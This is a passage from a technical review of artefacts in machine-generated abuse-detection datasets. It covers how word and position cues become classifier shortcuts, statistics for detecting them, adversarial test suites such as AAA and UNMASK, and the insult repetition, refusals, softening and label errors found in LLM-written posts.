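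A hypothetical example shows what the rule could cost. Recall is the share of true targets that a model finds. Suppose a model trained on banned-opening posts has a recall of 0.90 for later targets and 0.60 for targets at the opening, and 40% of real posts open with their target. Its overall recall is then

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.78

The loss compared with 0.90 is the share of posts that open with their target times the gap in recall, here 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. If only 10% of real posts opened with their target, the loss would be 0.03. The loss therefore depends on a share that Calabrese and colleagues could have measured in PLEAD.

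The ban might still be better than no ban. Suppose that without it nearly all synthetic posts opened with the target, and that a model trained on them had a recall of 0.95 for opening targets and 0.50 for later ones. Its overall recall on the same real posts would be 0.68. There is some reason to expect a difference in this direction, because a model can find targets by position alone if they always come first in its training data. If they never come first, it can rule out only one position and still has to learn what a target is. In the question-answering experiment by Ko and colleagues, BERT's performance fell less when the training answers came from later sentences than when they all came from the first. It still fell a lot, so a skew towards later positions also does harm.

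The loss would not show up on a synthetic test set made with the same ban. In the hypothetical example, such a test set would contain only later targets, so the measured recall would be 0.90. TARGET comes from the same writing procedure as U-PLEAD, so it is poorly suited to detecting this weakness, although it has a few opening targets in posts that break the ban.

The human-written test posts in PLEAD could show whether models trained on U-PLEAD miss targets at the beginning of a post. Models trained only on U-PLEAD did much worse on these posts than models trained on PLEAD. Calabrese and colleagues attribute this to the different combinations of labels in real posts. Missed targets at the beginning could also have contributed, but they don't report scores by target position. The test set has about 350 posts, so if 40% of them began with their target, a gap in recall as large as 0.30 would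 be easy to see.

Posts that open with their target despite the ban reduce the problem, because they break the pattern of targets never coming first. A newer generator that followed the instruction more faithfully would produce fewer of these posts, which would make the skew stronger.

### What takes the target's place?

A language model that cannot put the target first may keep starting posts with the same words. Four of the eight examples that Calabrese and colleagues give for the TARGET tests start in the first person: two with "I can't believe", one with "I support" and one with "I'm disappointed". The ban could have encouraged such openings, because they are an easy way to delay the target.

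Eight examples are too few to prove anything about this. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, two out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 65%. The opening could also have other explanations. The example for test 3 had to express disapproval of a hateful remark, which "I can't believe" does naturally. GPT-3.5 also tried to turn hateful posts into harmless ones in 29.30% of the cases that an expert checked, and a disapproving opening is one way to do that.

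The possibility still matters because stock openings could become artefacts themselves. If "I can't believe" were equally common in all classes, it would not help a whole-post classifier tell them apart, though a span labeller might learn to predict a target right after it. But openings often express an attitude, and phrases of disbelief and disappointment suit counter-speech, which is not hateful under PLEAD's policy. If these phrases occurred mainly in harmless posts, a classifier could learn to associate them with harmlessness and miss hateful posts such as "I can't believe they let these people vote".

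Balancing the plans would not prevent this, because Calabrese and colleagues controlled how often each requested phrase occurs with each class but left the opening words to the generating model. A researcher could check by generating one set of posts with the ban and one without, then counting how often each three- or four-word opening occurs in each class. A rise in stock openings under the ban would show displacement, and a difference between classes would show that a classifier could exploit those openings.

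### Choosing positions instead of forbidding one

Researchers could instead set a quota for each position. They would first count where targets appear in real posts, for example in the opening words, later in the first sentence, or after it. They would then assign positions to the plans in those proportions and specify each position in the prompt. A program would check each finished post and send back those with the target in the wrong place. The proportions should be the same in every class so that position doesn't help predict the label.

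Quotas are harder for a model to follow than a ban, because it has to put the target in a particular place. Models don't reliably follow instructions about order either. Vasileva cites a 2025 test of 36 models in which even the best followed a requested order of concepts only 75% of the time. A program can detect these failures, so they require extra generation but need not distort the dataset.

Researchers could also leave position out of the prompt and select posts afterwards. Suppose a model opens 80% of its posts with the target by default, and the goal is 40%. Keeping all the posts with later targets (20% of the total) and enough of the others to reach the right proportion would leave a third of the posts. U-PLEAD would still be large enough. Calabrese and colleagues generated more than 364,000 posts, and each of their mixed training sets was only as large as PLEAD's own, at most about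 11,000 examples. But they would have to select within each combination of target, phrase and class, or the selection could undo the balance that U-PLEAD was built for.

A training set can reasonably depart from the target positions found in real posts. If 40% of real targets are at the opening, a training set with the same share still rewards a model for looking there first. This improves average performance on similar posts but may reduce it on a platform where people write differently. Putting equal numbers of targets in each position weakens this tendency, but may lower performance on ordinary posts. Yu and colleagues found a similar drop for balanced search models on FEVER.

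Mixing in real posts restores some examples that open with their target, without any control of position. Calabrese and colleagues obtained most of their best results by training on a mixture of U-PLEAD and PLEAD. If 40% of PLEAD posts opened with their target and no U-PLEAD posts did, the share would be 10% in a mixture with 25% real data and 4% in a mixture with 10% real data. A model could no longer learn from either mixture that posts never open with their target, but posts that do would be only a quarter or a tenth as common as in real data.

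The mixture could also give a whole-post classifier a new cue. If the generator always followed the instruction, every training post that opens with its target would come from PLEAD. Roughly three quarters of PLEAD's posts are hateful, compared with about 55% of the U-PLEAD plans built around a target. An opening target would then be a weak sign of hate, but only because it marks the post as coming from PLEAD.

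Real posts also open with the target only in the pairings of group and insult that people write. "Immigrants are parasites" might appear in the mixture with its target first, but an unusual pairing would appear only in synthetic posts, with its target later. The mixture would contain no unusual pairings that open with the target, although unusual pairings are the reason for generating the data. Position quotas would provide these examples, because they apply to every pairing in the synthetic set.

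## How does a phrase become a shortcut, and how are shortcuts found?

Classifiers can learn patterns in wording as well as in position. A word becomes a cue when most of the training posts that contain it have the same label. During training, each hateful post with the word increases the word's contribution to the hate score, and each harmless post with the word reduces it. If most of these posts are hateful, the word ends up raising the score, whatever it means. Only harmless posts with the same word can correct this, and a dataset may contain very few of them.

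### Identity terms and punctuation

The best-known example is the word "gay". Early toxicity classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

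To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into templates such as "I am ..." (harmless) and "I hate all ..." (toxic). This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, and the sentences for one group differed from those for another only in the identity term. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages that contained the terms most skewed towards toxic comments. They matched the passages by length because short comments were toxic more often, so length could also serve as a cue.

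The probability that the classifier scored a random toxic template sentence above a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead lowered it to 0.946. The gain is small, but the comparison suggests that the cause was the missing harmless examples, not simply a shortage of data.

Jigsaw also ran Perspective API, a free service for scoring toxicity, which closes at the end of 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Outside researchers could measure its biases but not trace them to a source, because Jigsaw did not document its data and labelling well enough. In 29 of the papers, researchers used the scores to filter text for training language models. Such filtering may have removed harmless text about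 some groups, so a classifier's bias could also reach the models that later generate abuse data.

Some cues have nothing to do with any group. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. For tweets that BERT misclassified, they estimated which words had most influenced the prediction, both in the tweet itself and in the training tweets behind the prediction. They ignored words from a hate speech lexicon, which they regard as real signs of toxicity. The most influential remaining words and symbols included "you", "the", "is", "white", "trash", "@", the colon and the exclamation mark.

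They checked these by replacing each one with a blank token and counting how often the prediction changed. Blanking "you" changed it in 13.6% of the tweets, the colon in 11.1% and the exclamation mark in 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The figure for "white" was 33.3%, but that is harder to interpret because "white trash" is an insult, so blanking "white" may have removed real abuse from some tweets.

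### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

If the training data is available, the simplest way to look for cues is to count. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among posts with a given word and among all posts:

PMI(w, l) = log₂ [P(l | w) / P(l)]

Here w is the word and l is the label. A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about the label, and a PMI of 1 bit means the label is twice as common in examples containing the word as in all examples. Based on the figures in Dixon and colleagues' paper, the PMI with the toxic label is about 2.6 bits for "gay", 1 bit for "muslim" and 0.2 bits for "black".

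Suppose half the posts in a dataset are hateful, and a word appears in 400 posts, 260 of them hateful. The hateful share of posts containing the word is 0.65, so the word's PMI with the hateful label is log₂(0.65 / 0.5), or about 0.38 bits. PMI does not account for how often the word occurs. A word that appears only once, in a hateful post, gets the highest possible score in this dataset, 1 bit, although one post is no evidence of a pattern.

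Local mutual information (LMI) corrects for this by multiplying the logarithm by the number of posts that have both the word and the label, but it tends to overcorrect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports this for SNLI, a dataset of roughly 550,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. LMI ranked the word pair "in the" as most associated with contradiction, although only 42% of its occurrences had that label, against a base rate of a third.

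Román Jaimes therefore uses the logarithm of the count, which gives log-frequency LMI:

LF-LMI(w, l) = ln count(w, l) · ln [P(l | w) / P(l)]

LF-LMI ranked "nobody is" first, a phrase that always appeared with the contradiction label. It also put five word pairs containing a negation in the top 15, compared with one for plain LMI. But LF-LMI only ranks words and has no threshold above which a score counts as an artefact.

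Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard significance test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of posts with the word that have the label, p₀ is the share expected if the word made no difference, and n is the number of posts with the word. For the word that appears in 400 posts, z is (0.65 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.15 / 0.025 = 6. The observed share is six standard deviations above the share expected by chance.

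The four measures can disagree completely. In this hypothetical comparison, half of the dataset is again hateful, and each measure ranks a different word first:

| Posts with the word | Hateful | PMI (bits) | LMI | LF-LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 36 | 0.85 | 21 | 2.11 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 260 | 0.38 | 68 | 1.46 | 6.0 |
| 40,000 | 20,400 | 0.03 | 404 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

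Testing thousands of words at once produces some high z values by chance. SNLI has 28,000 distinct words, so Gardner and colleagues divided the significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, a strict correction that puts the threshold at about z = 5. They still found many more skewed words than a ranking by PMI would suggest, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near".

A high z shows that a skew is real, but the skew may still be tiny. At the same threshold, a word that appears in 400 posts is flagged only if 62% of those posts are hateful, while a word in 40,000 posts is flagged at 51.2%. In a synthetic dataset with hundreds of thousands of posts, almost any common word could exceed the threshold. PMI is worth reporting alongside z because it shows the size of the skew.

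More data does not remove a skew that comes from the writing process. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who starts from balanced examples but discards harmless ones that contain a certain word with probability r. The hateful share among posts with the word is then

p = 1 / (2 − r)

however many posts the writer produces. A share of 65% corresponds to discarding 46% of the harmless posts with the word. Hiring many writers helps if their habits differ, because the skews partly cancel out. By this reasoning, a dataset written by one language model resembles the work of a single very productive annotator.

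The feature in these formulas can be something other than a word. Gardner and colleagues also apply the test to pairs of verbs and prepositions, and it works just as well for "the target is among the first three words". Suppose 900 posts in a balanced dataset have this feature and 540 of them are hateful. The hateful share is 0.6 and z is 0.1 / √(0.25 / 900), which is again 6, so position would be a cue for the class of the post.

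However, if every post opened with its target, z would be 0, even though the skew could still mislead a span labeller. To catch this, the test has to use word labels instead of post labels. For example, suppose 10% of all words belong to a target, but the first word does in 300 of 1,000 posts. Then p̂ is 0.3, p₀ is 0.1 and z is about 21. Counting only one word per post matters because neighbouring words in the same post are not independent observations.

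### Is every correlation spurious?

Finding a skewed word does not settle whether a classifier should ignore it. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that complex language tasks are competency problems, which they define as tasks where no single feature carries information about the label by itself. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

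Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in praise, but it also appears in sarcasm and after negations, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole sentence. They accept that the correlation is useful for a system that only has to sort real reviews, but they object to treating success at that task as evidence that a machine understands language.

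The strict view is relevant to moderation, even though moderation also means sorting real posts, because how often a word appears in abuse differs between platforms and changes over time. A classifier that relies on those frequencies can fail when they shift, as the one trained on tweets about football commentators did.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the strict view treats different kinds of correlation as the same. He uses a toy grammar for three-part restaurant reviews, such as "the pizza / was / delicious". Suppose reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, and α is the strength of this tendency. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then (1 + α) / 2, or 75% when α is 0.5. "Pizza" and "delicious" both predict praise, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a review's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing"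 reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is an artefact in the usual sense, and it would mislead a classifier wherever diners prefer sushi.

The toy grammar also shows the opposite case, in which a word is decisive for sentiment without being correlated with it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing"), neither the adjective nor the negation predicts sentiment by itself, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. Real language almost never has the exact balance that the strict view requires. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify a spurious correlation without knowledge of the task.

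In abuse detection, slurs are the obvious counterexample to the strict view. Replacing a slur with a neutral name often makes a hateful post harmless, so the label does depend on the slur. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which affect the label but do not settle it, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones like "pizza". A model should take slurs into account without treating them as sufficient for an abuse label, because people quote slurs to criticise them and some groups use slurs about themselves. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flagged too many posts of both kinds.

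Under PLEAD's policy, a group's protected status is real evidence for the label, but the label should not depend on which protected group is named. A significance test cannot separate these two effects, but a written policy can, because it specifies which changes alter the label.

U-PLEAD meets the strict criterion for the phrases in its plans. For instance, Calabrese and colleagues made "are terrorists" equally common in every class, although they consider comparing any group to terrorists inherently derogatory. Like Eisenstein's balanced adjective, the phrase predicts nothing by itself but can still determine a post's class in combination with others.

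### Does the model use the cue?

A model trained on a dataset may or may not rely on a given skew in its word counts. Gardner and colleagues tested this on a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words. However, a single word is an unnatural input, and the model might treat the same word differently in a sentence.

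Another approach is to train a model on only part of the input. If it does well without information that the task requires, the remaining part must contain cues. Román Jaimes trained a small model on SNLI with the first sentence of each pair removed, which left nothing for the second to follow from or contradict. The model reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing the most common label and 89.4% for a model given both sentences.

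An abuse detection version could train one classifier on the target alone and another on the post without its target. A classifier given only PLEAD's dehumanising comparisons would do well, since nearly all of them come from one class. But a good score shows only that a shortcut is available, and a model trained on whole posts might not use it.

A poor score from a partial-input model doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that appear only in the full input, and they found such patterns in SNLI too. A model that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, plus a few trivial patterns from the first, solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

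The same thing can happen with groups and insults. Suppose a dataset has 100 posts for each of four pairings. Posts that pair "immigrants" with "parasites" or "women" with "terrorists" are labelled hateful, while posts with the two opposite pairings are labelled harmless because they contain counter-speech. Each group and each insult is then hateful exactly half the time, so a z-test on single words would find nothing, and neither would a classifier given only the group or only the insult. Yet the pairing predicts the label perfectly, with a z of 10 for each hateful pair, so a model could ignore the counter-speech.

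### Attacks built from the training data

Testers can add material to the input instead of removing part of it. The added material should not mislead a good classifier. *AAA* (Adversarial Attacks against Abuse; Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) uses this method, making four changes to a dataset's own test posts.

Two of the changes reverse the correct label. In one, the tool quotes an abusive post inside a harmless frame, such as "Here is what she said: '...' Bigotry in action". The researchers collected 317 of these frames from real tweets and checked that none expresses agreement with the quotation. In the other, the tool puts an abusive post in front of a harmless one, which makes the combined post abusive.

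The remaining two changes keep the label and add misleading words. The tool fits a simple word-count model to the training set and takes the 100 words that most strongly predict each class. It adds one to five harmless-looking words to an abusive post as hashtags, or abusive-looking ones to a harmless post. It excludes abusive-looking words that appear in a lexicon of offensive terms, because these could make a harmless post abusive. Three annotators unanimously approved all 100 abusive posts they checked and 87 of the 100 harmless ones. Most of the errors came from a single insult missing from the lexicon.

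The tool takes its cue words from the training data, so it adapts to each dataset's artefacts, whereas HateCheck uses the same sentences for every classifier. The AAA score is the geometric mean of a classifier's accuracies on the four sets. Random guessing scores 50%, and a classifier that gives every post the same label scores 0.

Calabrese and colleagues tested three classifiers on two collections of tweets. The Waseem collection is an extended version of the one with the football commentators, and the Davidson collection is the source of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' tweets. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that here only counts words. The others were BERT and a version of BERT trained to give less weight to 25 group names. All figures are percentages:

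| Collection and model | F1, ordinary test | Abuse quoted in a harmless post | Harmless post, abusive cue words | Abuse before a harmless post | Abusive post, harmless cue words | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, SVM | 82.18 | 51.93 | 59.46 | 45.53 | 33.28 | 46.51 |
| Waseem, BERT | 84.42 | 35.21 | 60.28 | 61.85 | 51.29 | 50.94 |
| Waseem, debiased BERT | 82.18 | 19.61 | 40.01 | 74.14 | 73.63 | 45.50 |
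| Davidson, SVM | 91.81 | 9.65 | 51.80 | 79.14 | 54.03 | 38.24 |
| Davidson, BERT | 95.76 | 4.12 | 41.49 | 96.88 | 95.59 | 35.47 |
| Davidson, debiased BERT | 94.39 | 1.21 | 26.86 | 99.28 | 97.87 | 23.72 |

Despite F1 scores of up to 96, no model did clearly better than guessing. Debiased BERT had the lowest AAA score on both collections. When the researchers added only the 25 group names to harmless Waseem posts, debiased BERT did better than ordinary BERT, with 56.86% correct against 50.00%. It did worse when they used all the cue words, and they suggest that it had shifted from relying on group names to relying on other words.

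Part of the difference arises simply because debiased BERT flags more posts in general. It correctly classified 82% of the unaltered harmless Waseem posts, compared with 92% for ordinary BERT. But the cue words also reduced its accuracy more, by 42 percentage points compared with 31, so the researchers' explanation probably holds for the rest.

A classifier can score higher on AAA because it misses abuse. The SVM had the best result on quoted Waseem posts, 51.93%, but it recognised only 54.50% of the abusive posts before they were quoted. Calabrese and colleagues recommend reporting the four results separately, along with F1. They also note that AAA does not fully test for bias against dialects, and that it is unsuitable where a platform counts any insult as abuse, since some of the frames insult the abuser.

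AAA also does not test the effect of position, because it always puts the added abusive post first and the hashtags last, and never moves a target within a post. It scores only the class of a post, so a span labeller that marks the wrong words can still pass.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

AAA draws its misleading hashtags from single words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches more widely by having a language model suggest possible shortcuts. For abuse detection, it uses CivilComments, a dataset of about 269,000 online comments labelled for toxicity and eight identity groups.

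The language model reads batches of comments without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any comment, such as a check for "idiot" or "stupid". It made 1,695 suggestions from a sample of 5,000 comments. Repairing faulty code and merging duplicates left 223.

UNMASK then tests whether each pattern is associated with the labels in one part of the data, and repeats the test on another part to filter out chance associations. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns that pass both tests. To see whether a classifier relies on a pattern, it first checks whether, in comments where the pattern is associated with the wrong label, the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.

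UNMASK's decisive check uses counterfactual edits, which change one property of a text while keeping its label. GPT-4o rewrites a comment to remove the pattern, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, judges whether the meaning that determines the label is preserved. If the edit reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut.

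All ten CivilComments patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Six of them contain identity terms, which between them cover six of the dataset's eight groups (all but "male" and "female"), although UNMASK never used the group labels. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the groups. These are the drops for some of the patterns in BERT:

| Pattern removed | Drop in the probability of "toxic" (percentage points) |
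|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
| Religious terms | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

The identity terms show the same problem that Dixon and colleagues described nine years earlier, and the "you" pattern matches one of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' findings. The insults are less clearly shortcuts. Removing "idiot" from a comment often makes it less toxic, and the classifier should then lower its score. A lower score is evidence of a shortcut only if the edited comment is still toxic. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label, but the label is probably harder to keep when the edit removes an insult than when it removes a "you".

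The drops are also upper limits on each pattern's effect, because when a comment contained several of the patterns, UNMASK by default removed them together and counted the whole effect toward each one. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

The check rejected patterns on other tasks. In film reviews, words of praise and criticism were strongly associated with the labels, but removing them while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test in the reviews passed. On a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the check in both BERT and RoBERTa. Its average drop was still 7.4 points, but it appears in only 1% of the examples with that label, so there may have been too few cases to confirm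 an effect.

UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be written as a true-or-false rule about the text. "A group name is among the first three words" is such a rule, so the method could test for a position cue in synthetic posts. Ravuru and Srivastava note that topic and style don't fit this form. If a generating model wrote its hateful posts in a slightly more formal tone than its harmless ones, a classifier could learn that difference, and UNMASK would probably not detect it.

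## Which artefacts do machine-generated abuse datasets carry?

Language models repeat a small set of insults, tone abuse down and write many posts that do not match their labels. Their posts also differ from human ones in style, which is most dangerous when only one class of a dataset is synthetic. Most of the evidence comes from comparing synthetic and human datasets. Few experiments test what classifiers learn from the differences, and some of those had unexpected results.

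### Repeated insults

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) counted the insults in human and synthetic data. Their task was rewriting toxic sentences in neutral words, not detecting them. The human data came from ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences paired with neutral versions. Five language models wrote toxic versions of ParaDetox's neutral sentences and, separately, of negative film reviews. The researchers trained the same rewriting model on each of the ten datasets and tested it on human-written toxic sentences.

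The human data contained 390 distinct insults, and the synthetic datasets contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3-32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most frequent one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. When trained on human data, the rewriting model scored 0.481 out of 1 on a combined measure of how well it removes toxicity, keeps the meaning and writes fluently. It scored 0.459 with the best synthetic dataset and 0.322 with the worst.

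Pletenev and colleagues consider the narrow vocabulary the root cause of the gap, but the number of distinct insults does not explain the scores well:

| Training data | Distinct insults | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 390 | 0.481 |
| Cogito v1 8B, from neutral sentences | 310 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3 72B, from neutral sentences | 293 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-32B, from film reviews | 386 | 0.338 |
| Llama 3 8B, from film reviews | 353 | 0.322 |

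The dataset with the fewest insults did better than all five datasets made from film reviews. Models trained on the review-based data lost most of their points for changing the meaning of sentences, so adding toxicity to text that was already negative probably did more harm than the lack of variety.

The repetition matters more to an abuse classifier than the number of insults. The classifier may miss insults the generator never used, and it may flag enthusiastic swearing unless harmless training posts contain the same swear words as abusive ones. Generators differ in how often they swear in harmless posts. For *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 groups and labelled the results by hand. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful posts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Jigsaw's Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful posts but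 only 46.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's posts could be useful as training data because they show that swearing is not always hateful.

Machine-generated abuse can draw on a narrow range of insults and still have a varied vocabulary overall. Casula had Llama 2 rewrite posts from two human abuse datasets and measured their lexical diversity with MTLD, which reflects how long a text continues before its words start to repeat. MTLD was about 52 for both human datasets and between 60 and 70 for the rewritten ones.

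Generators can also repeat whole sentences. *ToxiLab* (2024), a study of open models as generators of harmful posts, reports that "Get out of my sight" recurred word for word. The researchers removed exact copies, which is easy to do, but slight variations on the same sentence would remain.

### Refusals and softened abuse

Developers train most language models to avoid writing abuse, with uneven results. In *ToxiLab*, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B produced valid hateful posts at least 85% of the time. Bloom and two LLaMA models did so 10% of the time or less, and Gemma refused. Yet one of those LLaMA models produced valid harmful posts about politics at least 85% of the time. A dataset from a single generator can therefore contain plenty of one kind of abuse and almost none of another.

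Shen and colleagues collected 11,016 outputs, of which 3,178 (29%) were refusals, with rates ranging from 17% for Dolly2 to 43% for GPT-4. They removed the refusals, as Zhang and colleagues did for *PersonaHate*. If refusals labelled "hateful" stay in the data, a classifier may learn to treat apologies and warnings as hate.

Some of Casula's data may have this problem. In the main experiment, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral paraphrased about 30,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a dataset of human-written posts that covers seven kinds of identity, including gender, race and religion. Each paraphrase kept the label of its original. Two experts examined 3,000 paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, and found that 14% of Llama 2's outputs were failures, such as refusals or descriptions of the original post.

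The words most strongly associated with hate in Llama 2's paraphrases include "offensive", "derogatory" and "respectful". People normally use words like these to describe or criticise abuse, so these words probably come from the model's failed outputs. A classifier trained on this data could flag "That's derogatory, please be respectful" as hate.

Successful paraphrases were often much milder than the originals. No slurs remained among the ten strongest cues for hate in any identity category. One paraphrase turned a crude demand to stop some "queer feminist bullshit" into a request to "kindly halt this conduct". *ToxiLab* gives a clearer example: "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite." Kath and colleagues describe a similar effect in a 2025 study by Meguellati, in which language models explaining toxic content often left out the toxic expressions.

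A classifier needs examples of hateful posts that are mildly worded. But if a post has lost its abusive words and kept its label, the classifier can only learn the label from the remaining words, and the most distinctive of these is often the name of a group.

### Wrong labels

If a model softens a hateful post enough, the post's label becomes wrong. In Casula's sample, almost half of the paraphrases changed class, mostly from hateful to not hateful. Only half of the originals were hateful, so close to half of the hateful posts, and possibly many more, must have stopped being hateful when paraphrased. GPT-3.5 also tried to soften some of TARGET's hateful posts.

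Some paraphrases changed in the other direction, often because the model missed sarcasm. One original mocked the idea that it is "barbaric" for brown people to defend their home. The paraphrase called their resistance savage and presented this as the writer's own opinion.

To remove wrong labels, researchers often train a classifier on human posts and discard every synthetic post whose label it disagrees with. When Casula did this, the share of posts labelled hateful fell from 26% to between 2% and 4%, which implies that the classifier accepted only about 5% to 12% of the paraphrases labelled hateful. These rejections overstate the number of wrong labels, because a classifier trained on posts full of slurs will miss some of the milder hate. Filtering also favours posts with the cues the classifier already relies on, so its shortcuts can pass into the new dataset.

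Wrong labels also occur without safety training. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) trained GPT-2, an early model without such safeguards, on hateful posts and used it to generate more. A filter discarded about two thirds of the output, but its threshold was strict, so some of the discarded posts may have been hateful.

A generated post can have the right class but be about the wrong group. In another experiment, Casula gave older models, including OPT and Flan-T5, both a class and an identity category for each post. One setting produced only nonsense. In the others, 83% to 96% of the posts had the right class, but only 36% to 66% were about the right category. For example, a request for hate about age produced an insult about white men. Such errors matter little for a classifier that only separates hateful posts from harmless ones. But if researchers balance a dataset by the groups they requested,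 the groups that the posts are actually about may be far from balanced.

### Missing groups and stereotyped pairings

Paraphrasing also removes mentions of groups from a dataset. More than a third of the paraphrases that Casula examined no longer mentioned the original group. The losses were heaviest for gender, race and sexuality, and lighter for religion and disability. More than half of the posts about several kinds of identity mentioned only one or none after paraphrasing. Casula suggests this pattern arises because developers concentrate safety training on the most common targets of hate, but the study did not test this explanation.

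Where the paraphrases still named the group, its name became a stronger cue for hate. "Woman" was not among the ten words most associated with hate in any identity category of the human posts, but it was in five of the seven categories in Mistral's paraphrases. "Homosexual" also became a cue for hate, so these paraphrases recreate the problem that Dixon and colleagues found with "gay".

The lists also contain stereotypes. "Effeminate" is a strong cue for hate about sexuality in the Mistral data, "promiscuous" for hate about gender in the Mixtral data, and "foolish" for hate about disability in both. A classifier might learn that "promiscuous" is hateful only in posts about women and miss the same attack on another group. However, the lists show which words are associated with hate within a category, not how often a model uses each insult against each group.

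A direct test would count those pairings. Shen and colleagues' data would suit this test well because every model received the same six prompts for all 34 groups. Their results already suggest that human and synthetic posts about a group can differ. Perspective's F1 was between 0.80 and 0.85 on human posts about bisexual, gay and lesbian people, and 0.757 on those about straight people. The order was reversed on synthetic posts, where F1 was 0.67 to 0.75 for the first three groups and 0.834 for straight people. These scores do not show which words caused the difference. Evidence on personal names is weaker still, because none of these studies counts the names that models choose for targets.

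### Length, tone and grammar

Synthetic posts have a recognisable style even when they contain no abuse. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic replies to political posts on X in English and German. They gave the model, Qwen3 8B, three earlier exchanges by the same user and asked it to answer a fourth post. They generated one set of replies by prompting alone and another after training the model on 5,000 human examples.

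The prompted replies contained more positive emotion than the human ones and more conjunctions, which suggests longer and more complex sentences. They also covered a wider range of topics, so they were not more uniform in every respect. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish human, prompted and fine-tuned replies. Using only word counts, it identified prompted replies with an F1 of 0.78 in English and 0.83 in German, compared with 0.50 and 0.60 for fine-tuned replies. Training on human posts therefore made the style harder to recognise, although adding further features raised the F1 for fine-tuned replies to 0.64 and 0.69.

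People can recognise the style too. Casula's two experts classified 500 posts as human or synthetic with 88% accuracy. Three quarters of the posts were synthetic, so answering "synthetic" every time would have given 75%. Stiff and unusually polite wording was one of the signs that a post was synthetic. In the larger sample, only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases had incorrect or unrealistic grammar. A classifier trained only on such text may perform poorly on the misspellings and broken sentences of real posts.

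Asking a model for a different style can create a new artefact. When Casula told Llama 2 to rewrite posts more informally, the ten strongest cues for abuse in one dataset included three forms of "dude", "Hey", "Ugh", "Yo" and "gonna". Casula gave the same instruction for harmless posts, so the model must have used these words more often in the abusive ones. This is the closest published parallel to the stock openings that U-PLEAD's ban on mentioning targets early may have encouraged.

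It is unclear whether the informal wording harms classifiers. On HateCheck, the classifier trained on one informal dataset did slightly better than the one trained on its human originals (macro-F1 of 0.359 against 0.338), but the classifier trained on the other informal dataset did worse than its counterpart (0.470 against 0.519). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

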